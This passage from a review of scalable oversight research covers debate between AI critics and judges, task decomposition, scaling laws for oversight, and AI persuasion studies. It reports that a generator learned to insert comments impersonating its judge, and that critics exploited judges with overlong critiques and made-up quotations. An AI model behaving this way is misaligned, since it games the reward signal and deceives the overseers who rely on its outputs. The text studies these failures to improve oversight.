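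Adding a critic helped in three of five pairings of models. The judges accepted 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points fewer wrong solutions and rejected correct ones about as often as before. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising correct solutions. Those judges also checked much less themselves once a critic had responded, and summarised its disagreement as testimony instead of checking it. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge verifies the critic's claims, though five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

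On these tasks, removing the rebuttals from debate made no measurable difference, so nearly all the benefit came from one independent critique by a second model.

### People judging current models

Carro and colleagues tested debate on 507 people, using Claude Opus 4.5 for both the debaters and the single adviser. The questions were about scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. One was whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only funded exploratory research. Each person chose between two statements, read one exchange and chose again. The debaters wrote up to 100 words in each of three turns.

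Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate and judged alone. Among those with a single adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance. The gain from debate looks larger because that group started below the 50% expected from guessing. At the end, 53 of 92 people in the debate group and 39 of 80 in the single-adviser group were correct, so the gap between the groups could also be due to chance. Accuracy also rose in another group that read a debate, from 52.0% to 63.0%, but this gain was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

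Debate probably helped, but about two in five judgements were still wrong. People tended to be right more often when they were more confident. They rated their confidence at least 85 out of 100 in 28% of judgements, and 75% of those were right. Weighting separate votes by confidence gave a group accuracy of 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with one another first did not improve their answers.

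AI judges gave mixed results on the same material. When their instructions supplied no beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (not a statistically significant change), and a small Gemma model fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Experiments with AI judges are cheaper, but they may be a poor guide to how much debate helps people.

### Training on debated judgements

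A method that makes a judge more accurate on existing outputs may fail once a policy trains against that judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported more accurate judgements after debaters were trained to win, whereas earlier attempts had shown no significant gain. For RLHF, it matters more whether the answers themselves improve.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind on competition mathematics. They trained a model roughly as capable as Gemini 2.5 Flash both to write solutions, as the generator, and to argue that those solutions were wrong, as the critic. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two thirds of the problems itself, read the solution and the critique and voted eight times. The generator's reward was the share of votes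 in its favour, and the critic received the rest. Training used the correct answers only in a separate run, which served as an upper bound.

| Reward for the generator | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution only | 72.6% |
| Judge also reads the critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between the other two, a gain of only about two percentage points. (Kenton and colleagues also call this share "performance gap recovered", but their baseline is a policy trained on the judge's unaided verdicts, not the judge's own accuracy.) More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak with debate. Without debate, it fell as training continued, and a developer with no correct answers to check against would not know when to stop.

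Without a critic, the generator learned to insert comments impersonating the judge. These appeared in about 90% of its outputs before training was a third complete, while the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. The generator trained with a critic did not learn to do this, though it still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length, the critiques included made-up quotations from the solution and claims that the generator had misread the question. Letting the generator reply made the judge more reliable and brought accuracy close to what a single critique had achieved with the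 normal judge. Kenton and colleagues think critics will exploit the judge unless developers restrict what critics can do.

The result is encouraging because it concerns training, whereas many earlier experiments measured only judgement. But the judge was an AI model similar to the policy, and every problem had a definite answer. A person judging advice about a café may be fooled by different tricks.

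### Splitting a task into parts

Decomposition replaces one hard judgement with several easier ones. In the café case, a rater who can't assess a whole business plan might be able to check the rent against the lease, compare the wages with local pay and add up the monthly totals. Participants in Bowman and colleagues' study did something similar when they asked the model for facts and definitions before asking for help with the question.

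When a task is split into parts, the parts may still be too hard for a person to judge, so models can help. In recursive reward modelling, people train assistants on tasks simple enough to judge, use those assistants to help judge harder work, and repeat the process with still harder work. Each level depends on the judgements below it, which ultimately come from people.

Decomposition assumes that right verdicts on the parts add up to a right verdict on the whole. Even when they do, small errors accumulate. If a task has 20 parts and a rater judges each correctly 98% of the time, with independent mistakes, the rater gets all 20 right only 67% of the time. Checking the parts separately also doesn't reveal whether a part is missing. For example, every sentence of the café advice could be true even though none mentions the sixth month.

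Some tasks can hardly be split into parts. Whether a couple should risk their family's savings depends on the figures, their other prospects and how each of them would cope with failure, and how much each factor matters depends on the others. A rater could score each factor separately, but combining the scores would require the same judgement that splitting the task was supposed to avoid.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, finds that the evidence for checking intermediate steps comes mainly from mathematics and programming, and that open-ended work by AI agents often has no steps with answers that anyone can verify. Dividing an answer into steps may not help by itself either. In a side experiment, Kenton and colleagues told the generator to write its solutions in short numbered steps, without adding a critic. Accuracy peaked lower than in ordinary training and then fell quickly,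 perhaps because the format left the model less capacity for the mathematics.

### When the gap in ability grows

Methods that help people judge AI work have to keep working as models improve. Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, modelled oversight as a contest between a weaker overseer and a stronger system, and gave each an Elo rating. In chess, which uses the same scale, a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 9% of the points. In the model, skill at a particular kind of oversight rises with general ability, but only within a certain range. Below that range a system can't do the task at all, and above it further ability makes no difference.

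The analysis covered four games and a chain in which people trust one model to oversee a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. When the overseen system was 400 points stronger in general ability, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia (a party game of hidden identities), 10.0% in a game about backdoors hidden in code, and 9.4% in a war game. The rates were lower for even stronger systems.

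These figures come from simplified games, so they don't predict how often oversight of a real model would fail. But they suggest that success depends heavily on the task, and that even the best of the four methods would be unreliable across a large gap. A chain of small steps can also be unreliable. If each of five steps independently succeeded 90% of the time, all five would succeed only 59% of the time.

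A larger gap in ability between the critic and the judge can help, because a stronger critic can find errors that a weaker one would miss. But the judge must still be able to check the critic's claims, which becomes harder as the arguments move beyond the judge's understanding.

### Whether the truth wins arguments

If AI models can persuade people regardless of the facts, a judge may side with the better arguer even when that arguer is wrong. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of persuasion in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI model or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again.

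The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who could research the subjects in advance and earn bonuses. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated subject did, and the AI models moved opinions 4.6 points more than that. Coaching the debaters with the AI model that had beaten them did not close the gap. In another experiment, an AI model raised more money for Save the Children than professional fundraisers whose firm had previously worked for the charity.

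The AI models' main advantage seems to have been the amount of information they supplied. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to messages of human length and speed, the number fell to about 12, and the models were no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People also failed to notice falsehoods, as their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of that persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

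These conversations resemble consultancy more than debate, because nobody argued the other side. The policy questions also had no correct answer, so the study doesn't show that a false case would beat a true one. It does show that raters can't be expected to filter out false claims by themselves, so debate relies on the opponent to expose them. The AI models' persuasive effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, but that would be little protection in training, where a rater gives a verdict straight after reading.

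Other results cast more direct doubt on the idea that truth has a natural advantage. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss a debate after reading it. When all seven were copies of the same model, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer 16.5% of the time, while those in a wrong minority did so only 8.6% of the time. The pattern reversed in panels of different models, where judges in a correct minority gave up their answer 11.1% of the time and those in a wrong minority 27.8%. Kenton and colleagues used known answers to reward a critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The critic improved slowly, although the same model readily learned to classify solutions as right or wrong when that was its only task.

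Word limits can remove some of the advantage of writing more. They made the AI persuaders about as persuasive as humans and stopped Kenton and colleagues' critic from overwhelming the judge. But a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain, so a strict limit can also prevent an honest critic from making its case.
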